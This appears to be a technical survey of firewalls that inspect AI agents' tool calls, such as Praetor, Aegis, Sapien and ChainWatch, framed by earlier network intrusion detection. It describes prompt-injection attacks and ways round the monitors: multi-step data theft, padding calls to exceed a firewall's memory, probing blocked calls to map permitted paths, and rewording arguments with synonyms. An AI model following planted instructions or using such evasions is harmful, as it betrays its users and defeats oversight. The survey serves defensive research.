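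Inspectors still reassemble some overlapping data differently from the operating systems they protect. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested Snort, Suricata and Zeek on the nine ways in which two pieces of data can overlap, and found such differences in all three. Snort and Suricata let an administrator choose reassembly rules for each host, but these rules come from studies published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they treat overlapping IPv4 fragments. The standards for TCP and for IPv4, the older version of IP, do not settle which data a host should keep. The standard for IPv6, the newer version, has banned overlaps since 2017.

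Updating the rules would not be enough either, because they describe only pairs of pieces. Two pieces can be arranged in 13 ways, including those without an overlap, but three can be arranged in 409. In *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), Aubard, Mazel and colleagues tested all of these and found as many as 15 different behaviours among 23 implementations, depending on the protocol. They then used each implementation's rules for two pieces to predict how it would treat three, and succeeded in only 25 of 61 cases.

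### Rewriting the traffic

Following every possible reading soon becomes impractical for an inspector that does not know the host's rule, as Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) show in *Network Intrusion Detection*. In their example, an attacker sends two versions of each of four characters, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible texts, including "nice" and "root". With k such characters there are 2ᵏ possible texts, so a short stream of packets can exhaust the inspector's resources.

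The inspector could also raise an alarm at every inconsistent overlap, but legitimate traffic contains some of these too, and the alarm would not identify the attack. Running an inspector on every host would remove the ambiguity, because it could read the data after the host had reassembled it. Handley and colleagues set this option aside because a site could no longer monitor all its machines cheaply from a few points on the network.

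They proposed a normaliser instead, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites packets so that they can be read in only one way. It joins IP fragments before forwarding them, and splits the packet again only if the internal network requires it. When a sender repeats part of a TCP stream with different data, the normaliser replaces the new data with the first version. In the OPENCAFE example, it would change the late S back to a C, so the inspector and the host would both read OPENCAFE. If the attacker sent the S first, both would read OPENSAFE and the inspector would find the signature. This works whichever version the host would have kept.

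Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field to find the ambiguities, and arrived at more than 70 normalisations to correct them. They recommend applying a normalisation even when it stops no known attack, because it may block attacks that nobody has thought of.

Some of these corrections interfere with legitimate traffic. Every IP packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. An attacker can set the counter so that a packet reaches the inspector but not the host. The normaliser prevents this by raising low counters. However, the diagnostic tool traceroute relies on deliberately low counters to find the route to a machine, so it doesn't work through the normaliser. Handley and colleagues leave such choices to each site, and warn that designers tend to undervalue the protocol's original behaviour.

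The normaliser also has to store fragments and TCP data that the host has not yet acknowledged, so an attacker can try to fill its memory. A passive inspector that runs out of memory lets the attack through unseen. A normaliser can stop the traffic instead, but an attacker may be able to use this to cut off legitimate connections. When memory runs low, the normaliser can drop connections that make no progress and keep those that do, because an attacker would struggle to fake many active connections. Speed was less of a problem, as the prototype processed 100,000 packets a second in memory, which suggested that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions.

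Some ambiguities remain because they depend on the program that receives the data. TCP lets a sender mark a character as urgent, and some programs receive that character separately from the rest. If the sender marks the b in "robot", one program reads "robot" and another reads "root". Handley and colleagues could not remove this ambiguity without knowing the program's settings. They expected it to do little harm, since the setting normally stays the same throughout a connection and the inspector has only two readings to follow.

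### Connections that are already open

A normaliser or inspector that has just started has no record of connections already in progress, which Handley and colleagues call the cold start problem. Administrators occasionally have to restart such systems, for instance to change settings, so an attacker who keeps a connection open long enough can expect it to span a restart.

An inspection device has no good simple way to handle packets from connections it has no record of. The TCP scrubber, an earlier device of this kind, accepted only connections whose opening it had seen, so a restart cut off every legitimate connection in progress. If a device instead creates a record for every unknown packet, an attacker can fill its memory with records of connections that do not exist.

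Handley and colleagues found a way to use the protected host's response to check whether a connection exists. When a packet from outside belongs to no known connection, the normaliser removes its data, lowers its sequence number by one and forwards it. TCP hosts treat such a packet as a check that the connection is still alive. If the connection exists, the host replies with an acknowledgment, and the normaliser creates a record. Otherwise, the host rejects the packet or does not reply, and the normaliser stores nothing. A genuine connection loses no data, because the sender retransmits what was removed.

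This confirms that the connection exists, but it does not recover everything the two machines agreed on at the start. Each TCP machine announces a window, the amount of data it is ready to accept, and may discard anything beyond it. The window in bytes is

W = w × 2ˢ

where w is a number in each packet and s is a scaling factor that the machines exchange only when they open the connection. If w is 1,000, the window is 1,000 bytes when s is 0 and 128,000 bytes when s is 7. After a restart, the normaliser reads w but does not know s, so it cannot tell whether the host will accept a given packet. It can avoid the problem by removing the scaling option from every new connection, but this slows down transfers over long, fast links. The alternative is to save the records somewhere that survives a restart.

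### Fragments and effects

The same disagreement can occur within a single agent tool call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* that the code that approves a tool call and the code that runs it can parse it differently. Even if both always parsed each call the same way, an attack spread over several calls would remain a problem.

A host can't use the data in an IP fragment until it has joined the fragment to the others, and if one never arrives, the host eventually discards the rest. An inspector in the path can therefore hold the fragments back, join them and compare the result with its signatures. The only effect on an honest sender is a delay. If the attack matches a signature, the inspector can find the complete forbidden text before the host has acted on any of it.

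A tool call takes effect as soon as it runs. In the patent example, the agent compressed a document, deleted the original and then deleted all ZIP files. Joining the three calls produces a list of ordinary file operations that nowhere contains a command to destroy the only copy. The last call destroys the document because the earlier calls left the only copy in a ZIP file. None of the four ways of spreading harm over a session requires a forbidden object that a gateway could rebuild and match.

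The gateway also cannot hold back every call until the set is complete, because an agent usually needs the result of one call to choose the next. Deciding on each call as it arrives may be early enough in the patent example, since blocking the third call saves the ZIP file and the document with it. But when each step adds to the damage, as with repeated adjustments to a heating system, some harm is done before the pattern becomes visible.

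A few attacks on agents resemble fragmented packets. If an agent writes a malicious program to a file in several parts and then runs it, the gateway can inspect the finished file before allowing the call that runs it. If the calls don't produce a complete object to inspect, the gateway needs a rule about the sequence of calls, such as which call may follow which.

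## Checking the order of tool calls against an automaton learned from past runs

A published standard sets the order of steps in an internet phone call, but ordinary programs have no such standard. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of New Mexico wanted to detect intrusions into Unix machines, so they learned the normal order by recording programs as they ran. A firewall for AI agents can learn the normal order of tool calls in the same way if the agent's work is regular enough.

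### Short runs of system calls

A program opens files and uses the network by making requests to the operating system, called system calls. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, reasoned that programs damage a system through these calls, so an intrusion should leave traces in them. They recorded which calls followed which within a short distance and compared later runs with the record.

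In their worked example, a normal run consists of the calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap and close. For each call, the record lists the calls that came one, two and three places later. Suppose a new run has open in fourth place instead of mmap. Four of its pairs are then missing from the record. A run of L calls, compared over a distance of k, contains

k(L − (k + 1)/2)

pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3 that makes 18, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

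In the main test, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 messages to sendmail, a widely used mail program, covering as many kinds of normal use as possible. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the record, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The local order of a program's calls stays stable even when whole runs differ, because its code is the same in every run.

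With a window of six calls, successful intrusions had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two addresses kept forwarding mail to each other, had a rate of 1.8%. One sendmail intrusion scored 0.3% and a run of another scored 1.5%, so any threshold low enough to catch every intrusion would also have flagged the fault. Forrest and colleagues did not set a threshold. They also ignored the calls' arguments, and they expected to miss any intrusion that used a normal sequence, such as one by a thief logged in to someone else's account.

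Later work from the same group moved closer to a usable defence. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour from live use as well as from artificial tests. For *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (2002), Somayaji built a Linux extension that slowed a program down when its recent calls looked unusual. Delaying a legitimate program does less harm than blocking it, which matters if the detector is often wrong.

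### What Praetor learns

Dang adapted this method to agents in a gateway called Praetor. Before deployment, a profiler builds an automaton, or state machine, from traces of harmless runs. During a session, the gateway tracks the agent's position in the automaton and blocks any call that the automaton doesn't permit at that point.

Each state consists of the name of the latest tool and the names of up to w tools called before it. After call j, the gateway's record is

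sⱼ = (tⱼ ; tⱼ₋w, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The window, w, is three by default. Two calls to the same tool lead to different states if different calls came before them. The profiler adds a transition whenever one state follows another in a training trace. The record excludes arguments and results, so the gateway cannot retain an address or an amount from earlier in the session.

The profiler does use arguments to set limits on each move. For a number, it lowers the smallest value in the training traces by 5% and raises the largest by 5%. If the agent paid refunds of $20 to $200 on a certain move, Praetor accepts amounts from $19 to $210 there. For free text, a language model converts each training value into a list of 384 numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The profiler averages these lists and measures how far the most distant training text lies from the average. Praetor accepts new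 text up to that distance plus a small margin. If an argument has a fixed set of options, or its name marks it as sensitive, as with a file path, Praetor accepts only exact values from the training traces.

To avoid learning from too few examples, the profiler deletes states from which it has seen fewer than three moves, and repeats this until none remain. Taken literally, this rule would delete the last call of every workflow, since nothing follows it, then the call before that, and so on back to the start. The working version let 98 of 100 harmless test tasks finish, so it must treat final calls differently.

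When the agent makes a call, the gateway checks that the automaton has a transition from the current state to that tool and that the arguments are within the limits. If both hold, it forwards the call and advances to the new state. Otherwise it blocks the call, returns an error to the agent and stays in the current state. The profiler does most of the computation beforehand, so the median decision takes 2.2 milliseconds.

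Suppose that in every training trace the customer-service agent calls read_ticket, then write_summary, then send_email. When the agent starts a session by reading the planted ticket, the gateway enters the read_ticket state, which allows only write_summary as the next call. If the agent calls send_email next, the call fails, whatever address the attacker chose.

If the attacker lets the agent write the summary first, the order of calls is normal, and only the limits on the address can still block the attack. A list of exact addresses would block replies to every new customer. A similarity limit loose enough to accept the variety of real customers' addresses may also accept the attacker's. Neither limit takes into account that the address came from the text of the ticket, because Praetor does not record that.

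### Aegis and the multi-step tests

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes the per-call firewall that Dang compared Praetor with. Aegis first extracts all text from a call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then searches it for 22 patterns that indicate attacks, such as database commands hidden in a query or attempts to read password files. Finally, it checks the call against the operator's policies. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

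In their own test, Yuan and colleagues ran 48 attacks of known types, and Aegis blocked them all. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries with the word OR in a condition, a pattern that also occurs in a common attack. If errors were independent, this rate would interrupt about 11% of ten-call sessions, but these errors would mostly affect agents that often use such conditions.

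The 48 attacks resemble the patterns that Aegis searches for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of performance on attacks without suspicious text. Dang tested both firewalls on Agent Security Bench, a public benchmark, with 1,000 attempts per attack type in each scenario. The table shows average attack success rates for three agents that followed fixed routines in customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration.

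| Type of attack | No firewall | Aegis | Praetor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions given directly to the agent | 86.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Instructions planted in content | 78.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Data theft in several steps | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instructions hidden in a tool | 68.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Manipulation of the agent's memory | 72.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
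| Average | 79.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Aegis stopped more than half of the multi-step thefts, presumably because some of their calls contained text that matched its patterns. Praetor stopped the rest. The two did equally well on direct instructions, so keeping a session record helped most when the harm was spread over several calls.

A simple list of permitted tools, with no memory of earlier calls, would have provided some of that advantage. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of the multi-step thefts failed because the final tool never appeared in the training traces, so the list would have stopped them too. The share was 28% for database administration and 15% for operating-system tasks. In the remaining cases, the agent normally used the tool, but not at that point in the sequence, so the gateway needed the session record to detect the attack.

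The attacks that got past Aegis 75% of the time came from a separate set of 200, which Dang wrote to exploit Aegis's lack of context. Each consists of three harmless calls followed by a harmful one. Without a firewall, 94% succeeded, and with Praetor, none did. Praetor's result follows from how Dang constructed the attacks, because the final call always requires a move that the automaton does not contain. Dang presents the test as a diagnosis of Aegis's weakness, not as an evaluation of Praetor.

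### What a window of three forgets

The 200 attacks were also short enough that Praetor still had the order of all the earlier calls on record when it checked the harmful fourth call. After three calls, a gateway with a window of three still has the names of all three, and the unfilled place in the window shows that the session has only just begun.

Shortening the window to two let through 45% of the attacks, and shortening it to one let through all of them. That 100% is higher than the 94% that succeeded with no firewall, so it probably counts attacks that passed the gateway, whether or not they achieved their goal. Dang selected a window of three as the best setting for the scenarios in the study. The experiments do not show how Praetor would perform if the attacker put more harmless calls between the steps of the attack.

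To see what could go wrong, suppose the customer-service agent has a fourth tool, open_record, which displays a customer's payment details. In normal use, the agent never sends an email after opening a record.

| Session | Calls in order |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a record | open_record, read_ticket, write_summary, read_ticket, write_summary |
| Normal, with an email | read_ticket, write_summary, read_ticket, write_summary, send_email |
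| Attack | open_record, read_ticket, write_summary, read_ticket, write_summary, send_email |

The first five calls of the attack are the same as in the first normal session, so Praetor allows them. Before the sixth, Praetor has only the names of the last four calls: read_ticket, write_summary, read_ticket, write_summary. These don't show that the agent opened a payment record earlier. The second normal session reaches the same state just before its email, so Praetor also allows the email in the attack, unless the limits on the email's arguments stop it.

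A window of four would prevent this attack, but the attacker could have the agent handle another ticket first, if the training traces include sessions with three tickets in a row. No fixed window solves the problem, but a stored "record opened" flag would, because it stays set however many calls follow. A SIP firewall similarly continues to treat a call as established through any number of messages. However, someone has to know in advance that the system should track whether a record has been opened.

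The window also prevents Praetor from counting more than four repeated calls. After four read_ticket calls in a row, a fifth leads back to the same state. If five reads in a row are common enough in the training traces to survive the deletion of rare states, the gateway will also allow a hundred. Dang acknowledges that an attacker could use this to extract data slowly, and suggests a separate limit on the rate of calls.

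Lengthening the window makes more harmless tasks fail. With 15 tools and a window of length w, there are at most 15ʷ⁺¹ possible states, which is 50,625 for a window of three and more than 11 million for a window of five. Most of these never occur, but the training traces are still spread over more states, so each state has fewer examples. More states then fall below the minimum number of examples, and the profiler deletes legitimate steps. Dang found that the share of harmless tasks that failed rose from 2.0% with a window of three to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five.

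### How much depends on the arguments

An attacker who knows the permitted order can follow it. To estimate how often an attack would fit by chance, Dang joined 1,000 data-theft endings to harmless openings and checked the combined sequences against the automaton for the customer-service agent. Fourteen followed a permitted path. When Dang ran these 14 with the actual agent, the limits on text arguments blocked them all.

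Fourteen trials are too few to show that the limits are reliable. If each attack succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 14 failures would be (1 − p)¹⁴. Dang's 95% confidence interval includes every p for which that chance is at least 2.5%, so its upper end is

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/14) ≈ 23%

Even at that rate, only about three of the original 1,000 attacks would have succeeded. But an attacker who learns which paths the gateway permits will use only those, so 23% is the relevant bound for that attacker.

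An attacker can easily learn the permitted paths. The gateway stays in the same state after it blocks a call, so an attacker who can make the agent try one call after another learns from each answer whether a move is permitted. In a simulation with 100 such tries, Dang recovered 88% of the permitted moves, including those to all of the agent's high-value tools. Attacks that used this knowledge still succeeded only 1.2% of the time, because the limits on argument text rejected nearly all the harmful arguments. Dang concludes that keeping the automaton secret offers little protection and that most of the protection comes from the argument limits.

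Those limits are weaker against careful rewording. Dang replaced words with synonyms in 500 attack texts, and 18% of the variants stayed within the limits. Using a different language model to compare the texts reduced this only to 16.5%. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments reduced it to 0.4%, but that result depends on the operator having listed every sensitive argument.

Checking an argument against past values also requires little session state. Praetor sets limits for each move, so the same tool can have different limits at different points, but a per-call filter could apply a rougher version of this check. When Dang switched off the text comparison, the success rate of attacks hidden in tools rose from 3.0% to 18.5%. Checking only the order of calls would therefore have made the firewall much weaker than it appears in the table.

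### Agents without a fixed routine

Learning from past runs works only if future runs resemble them. Dang also tested two agents with more varied work, a travel planner with 32 tools and a research assistant with 64. Attacks on them succeeded 8.6% and 12.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the three agents with fixed routines. When an agent has many legitimate ways to do a job, the automaton has to allow more sequences of tool calls, some of which an attacker can use.

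An AI agent's runs can be quite regular, even though its language model chooses each step afresh and has no fixed code to follow. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata from twelve public collections of traces, from agents that wrote software, browsed the web or served customers. Each state records only the latest activity, which can be a message, a tool call or a tool result. Even so, automata with 7 to 43 states could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in traces that were not used to build them.

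One customer-service benchmark included traces from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7. A single automaton built from all four models' traces could follow every step in them. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of an agent's steps depends more on its tools, tasks and instructions than on the model. But because the automaton was built with traces from every model, the result does not quite show that an operator could change models without retraining the gateway. Separate automata for the four models shared only 80 to 92% of their transitions, so a gateway trained on one model would probably block some normal steps of another.

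If the tools shape the order of calls, changing the tools should disrupt that order, and Dang's results fit this. After Dang replaced a fifth of an agent's tools, Praetor caused 24% of harmless tasks to fail. The failure rate fell to 3.8% once people reviewed and approved 350 blocked sequences. Dang estimates the review at 8.75 hours, or a minute and a half per sequence, which leaves little time to notice an attack.

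Cho and colleagues also give a formula for how many traces a profiler needs. Suppose an agent has r legitimate transitions, and each appears in a given trace with a probability of at least p. To see all of them at least once with a probability of 1 − δ, it is enough to record

N = (1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent traces. For a software agent with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5%, N is 693. Praetor's longer memory creates more transitions, 620 for a customer-service agent, and the same formula then gives about 940 traces. Dang's main experiments used 500, of which 100 were set aside for testing. When Dang increased the number to 5,000, the share of harmless tasks that failed dropped from 2.0% to 0.2%, while attack success stayed low at 2.6%.

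The traces must also be free of attacks. An attacker who can influence the agent during the recording period can make the profiler treat a theft as normal. Dang therefore recommends recording in an isolated test environment with prepared requests. This keeps attacks out of the profile, but invented requests will miss some of what real users do. Forrest and colleagues faced the same choice between artificial messages and real mail, and thought a combination would probably work best.

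Even a profile that fits well may not separate good sessions from bad ones. Cho and colleagues tested whether failed runs fitted the automaton less well than successful ones, and found that fit predicted the outcome no better than chance. Their automata rejected at least 99.9% of randomly shuffled traces, but were less sensitive to a missing step, which is the sign of the simple version of the planted-ticket attack. In one collection, the automaton detected only 61% of traces with a single step deleted. An attacker can pass such an automaton by keeping every pair of neighbouring steps normal. Praetor's longer window makes this harder, but an attacker can still pass by keeping longer sequences of steps normal.

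The automaton was more useful as a source of statistics. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unlikely the run's transitions were. On a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs, the classifier gave a randomly chosen unsafe run a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one 89% of the time. Such scores could help to decide which sessions a person should review. To block calls automatically, an operator would have to choose a threshold, and many safe runs could score above it.

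### Listing dangerous sequences instead

A gateway can also block known bad sequences and allow everything else. This approach needs no training traces and can protect an agent whose work varies, but it misses any sequence that nobody has listed. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a firewall with seven such sequences. One is reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. Another is listing files, disabling a safety feature and deleting in bulk.

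AgentTrust searches the whole session history for the steps of each sequence in order. Other calls may come between the steps, so an attacker cannot hide a step by adding harmless calls, as in the example with the payment record. The firewall raises an alert once a minimum number of steps has matched. But it would probably miss the patent attack from the STAC benchmark, because at most the last step of that attack, deleting all ZIP files, resembles anything in the seven sequences.

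Yang's benchmarks do not test the sequences, so nobody knows how well they work. The benchmarks contain 930 scenarios, each with a single action, and the test program clears the session between them. Switching off the session tracker left accuracy unchanged at 95.0% on one benchmark and 95.4% on the other, and cut the median time per action from about 2 milliseconds to a quarter of a millisecond. Yang acknowledges this and plans a benchmark of multi-step attacks. It is also unclear whether an alert blocks an action. An illustration shows the firewall blocking the final step, but in the published algorithm the alert raises only the risk score, not the verdict.

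Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose a more general version that describes attacks in six stages: exploring the tools, building trust, injecting instructions, gaining access, spreading to other systems and taking data out. A call does not show which stage it belongs to, so ChainWatch would estimate the stage with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of unseen states from observations. The model would take 20 numbers per call, describing features such as the type of action, the sensitivity of the arguments and any sign of instructions in the result. ChainWatch would then apply five rules to detect suspicious progressions within the last ten calls.

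ChainWatch exists only as a design. Narayan and colleagues have not estimated the model's probabilities from data, because they found no suitable collection of labelled sessions. They traced five known attacks through the rules by hand and assigned the stages themselves. They conclude that ChainWatch would raise a critical alert in all five cases, although in one the only rule they cite is meant to give a warning. The rule against data theft applies only when an agent reads sensitive data and sends it out within five calls, so an attacker could avoid it by waiting for a sixth.

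One of the five cases also shows how such rules could block honest users. An attacker makes a banking agent check the balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer money. Narayan and colleagues reason that ChainWatch would warn at the third call and block the fourth. A customer paying a new plumber would make the same four calls in the same order. An automaton trained on the bank's normal sessions would learn this order from honest customers and then allow the theft, unless the amount or the payee's details fell outside its limits. A gateway could distinguish the theft from the honest payment by checking the calls against a policy written for the user's specific request.

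## Checking tool calls against a policy written for the user's task

A general-purpose assistant with access to its user's mail, files and bank account has no normal order of calls that a gateway could learn from past runs. It may read the inbox and then send money either because the user asked it to pay a bill or because an attacker planted instructions in an email.

Operators can still write useful rules in advance if the agent's field is narrow. AWS lets them write policies about the order of an agent's calls, and its documentation includes one named TransferToLookedUpAccount. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gateway with rules of this type for particular fields, such as telecom customer service. The gateway reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection on the DTap benchmark from 57.9% to 5.9%. It did not affect harmless telecom tasks, but these only required the agent to read data.

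An assistant that handles many kinds of task needs a rule derived from each request, because a fixed rule cannot suit them all. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a request to refund a payment with a request to summarise the inbox. If a fixed rule permits send_money, an attacker can steal money during the summary, but if it forbids send_money, the agent cannot make the refund.

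### Writing the rules before the agent starts

Sapien is a gateway that Tiffany and colleagues developed mainly at Google. A language model writes a separate policy for each request. The model receives the user's prompt and the documentation of the available tools, but not the emails, web pages or other data that the agent will read, so an attacker cannot use that data to influence the initial policy. The model then reviews the policy against a checklist and corrects it.

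The approach builds on Conseca, which *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed as a way to write a separate policy for each task. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now uses the design in its platform for business agents.

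Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian left rules that span several actions to future work, noting that one email may be harmless while a flood of them is not. Sapien adds such rules. Its policies can require one call before another, offer a choice of calls, allow repetition, or let the steps of two independent jobs interleave freely. They can also save a call's result and use it in conditions on later calls. The policy writer expresses these conditions as short Python functions.

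The gateway converts the policy into an automaton. Praetor's automaton for learned call order stores only the names of the last few tools called, but Sapien saves every result the policy specifies and keeps it until the task ends. An attacker cannot erase a saved result by adding harmless calls.

Sapien's record is a set C of pairs (q, ρ), where q is a position in the automaton and ρ contains the results saved on the way there. The gateway allows a call to tool t with arguments p if

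for some (q, ρ) in C, a move from q permits t, and its conditions hold for p given ρ

When the call returns, the gateway advances every pair that permitted the call, saves the result if the policy requires it, and discards the other pairs.

The record needs several pairs because a call may fit the policy in more than one way. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Both jobs begin with a search of the inbox, so the first search could belong to either, and the gateway keeps a pair for each. When the agent forwards a message, only one pair has a saved search result that contains Acme's invoice, and the gateway discards the other.

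### A refund, call by call

Tiffany and colleagues use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week" to show why a policy needs memory. The agent needs two tools, list_transactions and send_money. A list allowing only those tools would stop the agent from emailing the user's bank history to a stranger, but it would permit a payment of any amount to any account.

Adding conditions on the arguments doesn't solve this if they have to be fixed in advance, because the request contains neither a name nor an amount. The agent finds both in the transaction history. A Sapien policy can refer to that history before anyone knows what it contains. In simplified notation, it might be:

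list_transactions, saved as T; then send_money, with recipient ∈ senders(T) and amount ∈ amounts(T)

where senders(T) and amounts(T) cover only last week's incoming payments. If Dana sent the user $40 last week and nobody else sent anything, the two kinds of policy give these verdicts:

| Call that the agent proposes | Tool list | Stateful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Dana $40 before reading the history | Allowed | Blocked |
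| Pay Dana $40 after reading the history | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay Dana $4,000 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pay an unknown account $40 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pay Dana another $40 after the refund | Allowed | Blocked |
| Email the history to an outside address | Blocked | Blocked |

The gateway blocks the second refund because the policy contains only one send_money step. It blocks the payment to the unknown account, however persuasive the planted instructions were, because nobody with that account appears in T. Even if the attacker can change what the agent reads, they can't change the test the gateway applies to the agent's calls.

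However, changing the data can be enough. Suppose Dana sent $900 and the attacker sent one cent in the same week. Then senders(T) contains both names, and amounts(T) contains both sums. As Tiffany and colleagues describe the policy language, each condition tests one argument, so this policy would also allow a payment of $900 to the attacker. A condition that tested the recipient and amount together would limit the attacker to a refund of one cent. It would still allow either refund, because the request does not make clear which sender the user meant.

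### Policies that depend on a document

For some requests, even the choice of tools depends on a document the agent has not yet read. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the policy writer cannot know whether the list will require an email, a payment or a calendar entry. A policy that allowed every tool after the agent fetched the page would offer almost no protection.

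Sapien instead lets the policy writer leave a gap in the policy. At first, the agent may fetch only that page. The gateway then gives the page's text to the policy writer, which produces a smaller policy for the tasks on the list. The gateway inserts this policy in the gap. If the list says to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and to email Alice a summary of a file, the new policy permits one message to accounting and one to Alice.

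The policy writer now reads text from outside the prompt, which the original design was meant to prevent. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has in effect made the page part of the request, and that an attacker who can edit the list does not need prompt injection. This is reasonable if only the user can write to the list. But Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which planted messages made an agent add two harmful items to its user's to-do list. A deferred policy written from that list would allow the agent to carry them out.

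Python code also cannot determine whether an email accurately summarises a file. For such checks, a policy can send a language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the proposed email accurately summarises the file's saved text. The model receives only the two texts. Instructions hidden in the file may cause a wrong answer, but the policy's other conditions still apply, so the agent can send only one email, and only to Alice. A wrong "no" can also stop the user's task.

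### Testing policies against a hijacked agent

Most prompt injection tests measure how often an agent follows planted instructions, so the result depends partly on how well the agent's model resists them. Tiffany and colleagues removed this factor by assuming that the attacker fully controls the agent. They asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

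They also assumed that every yes-or-no check gives the answer the attacker wants, and that a deferred policy allows everything if the attacker could have influenced its source. They assumed that only the original policy writer, and later policies based on clean data, worked as intended. An attack counted as blocked if the policy forbade a tool the attack needed. It counted as successful if the policy allowed the benchmark's own attack sequence, or if a model playing the attacker found another way to carry out the attack. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

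The first benchmark, AgentDojo, has 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The second, Toolathlon, was introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) to test agents on long tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. Toolathlon has no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212. For comparison, they had a model write a list of allowed tools for each task. The table shows the share of attacks each type of policy blocked.

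| Model that wrote the policy | AgentDojo: tool list | AgentDojo: Sapien | Toolathlon: tool list | Toolathlon: Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

The Toolathlon figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash cover all 212 attacks. The other models were tested on only 40, so a single attack changes their score by 2.5 percentage points.

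The tool list does well on AgentDojo because the tools a task needs usually aren't enough to carry out the attack paired with it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that many users' tasks only require reading data, while the attacker needs to send or change something. The tools needed for the task were enough for the attack in only 17% of the benchmark's original 629 cases. A list of exactly the tools each task needs would therefore have blocked about 83% of the attacks, close to what Tiffany and colleagues measured on the larger set, so remembering earlier calls could add little.

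On Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues chose goals that an attacker could pursue with the task's own tools and data. A tool list can do little about such attacks, so the choice of goals largely explains its low score. Sapien scored twice as high because its policies also limit how the agent may use each tool.

The gain looks more similar across the two benchmarks when measured by the share of attacks that get through. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien stopped about half of the attacks that the tool list allowed, reducing the share that got through from 13.6% to 6.6% on AgentDojo and from 67.6% to 35.4% on Toolathlon.

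Not all of this improvement comes from session state. Sapien can also restrict an argument to a fixed value, such as the name of the file the user asked for, which a per-call filter could do too. The tool lists had no conditions on arguments, and the model wrote them without the review that Sapien's policies received. Tiffany and colleagues did not test a policy like Conseca's, with fixed conditions on arguments but no memory, so their results do not separate the effect of memory from that of more detailed rules.

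The same kind of defence lets fewer attacks through in live tests. AgentDojo has a built-in tool filter, in which the agent's model chooses the tools it needs before reading any outside data. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results from published logs of a GPT-4o agent. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the filter and 45.7% without it, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Tool lists allow 13% to 17% of attacks in the worst-case test because it assumes the agent resists none of them.

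### Attacks that change only the content

Of the attacks that Sapien's policies allowed, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of a text. In one Toolathlon task, the user wants a walking route across a campus saved to a file, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. In another, the agent compiles interview feedback on a job candidate, and the attacker wants to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The harmful version uses the same tools in the same order and writes to the same file as the honest one.

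Saving earlier results would help only if the gateway could compare their meaning with the new text. The yes-or-no checks are meant to do this, but in the test, all of them were assumed to fail. The real figure should be lower wherever the checking model resists the attack, but Tiffany and colleagues did not measure how often it does. The group also includes attacks in which the user told the agent to follow a document that the attacker could change.

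One of AgentDojo's goals requires only that the agent include a certain sentence in its answer. This goal accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark. An answer to the user is not a tool call, so no gateway between the agent and its tools could have blocked it.

Another 16% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo worked because Sapien often doesn't restrict tools that only read data. In these cases, the attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a particular web address. A stricter policy would prevent this, but it might also stop an agent from visiting pages that it needs but nobody anticipated.

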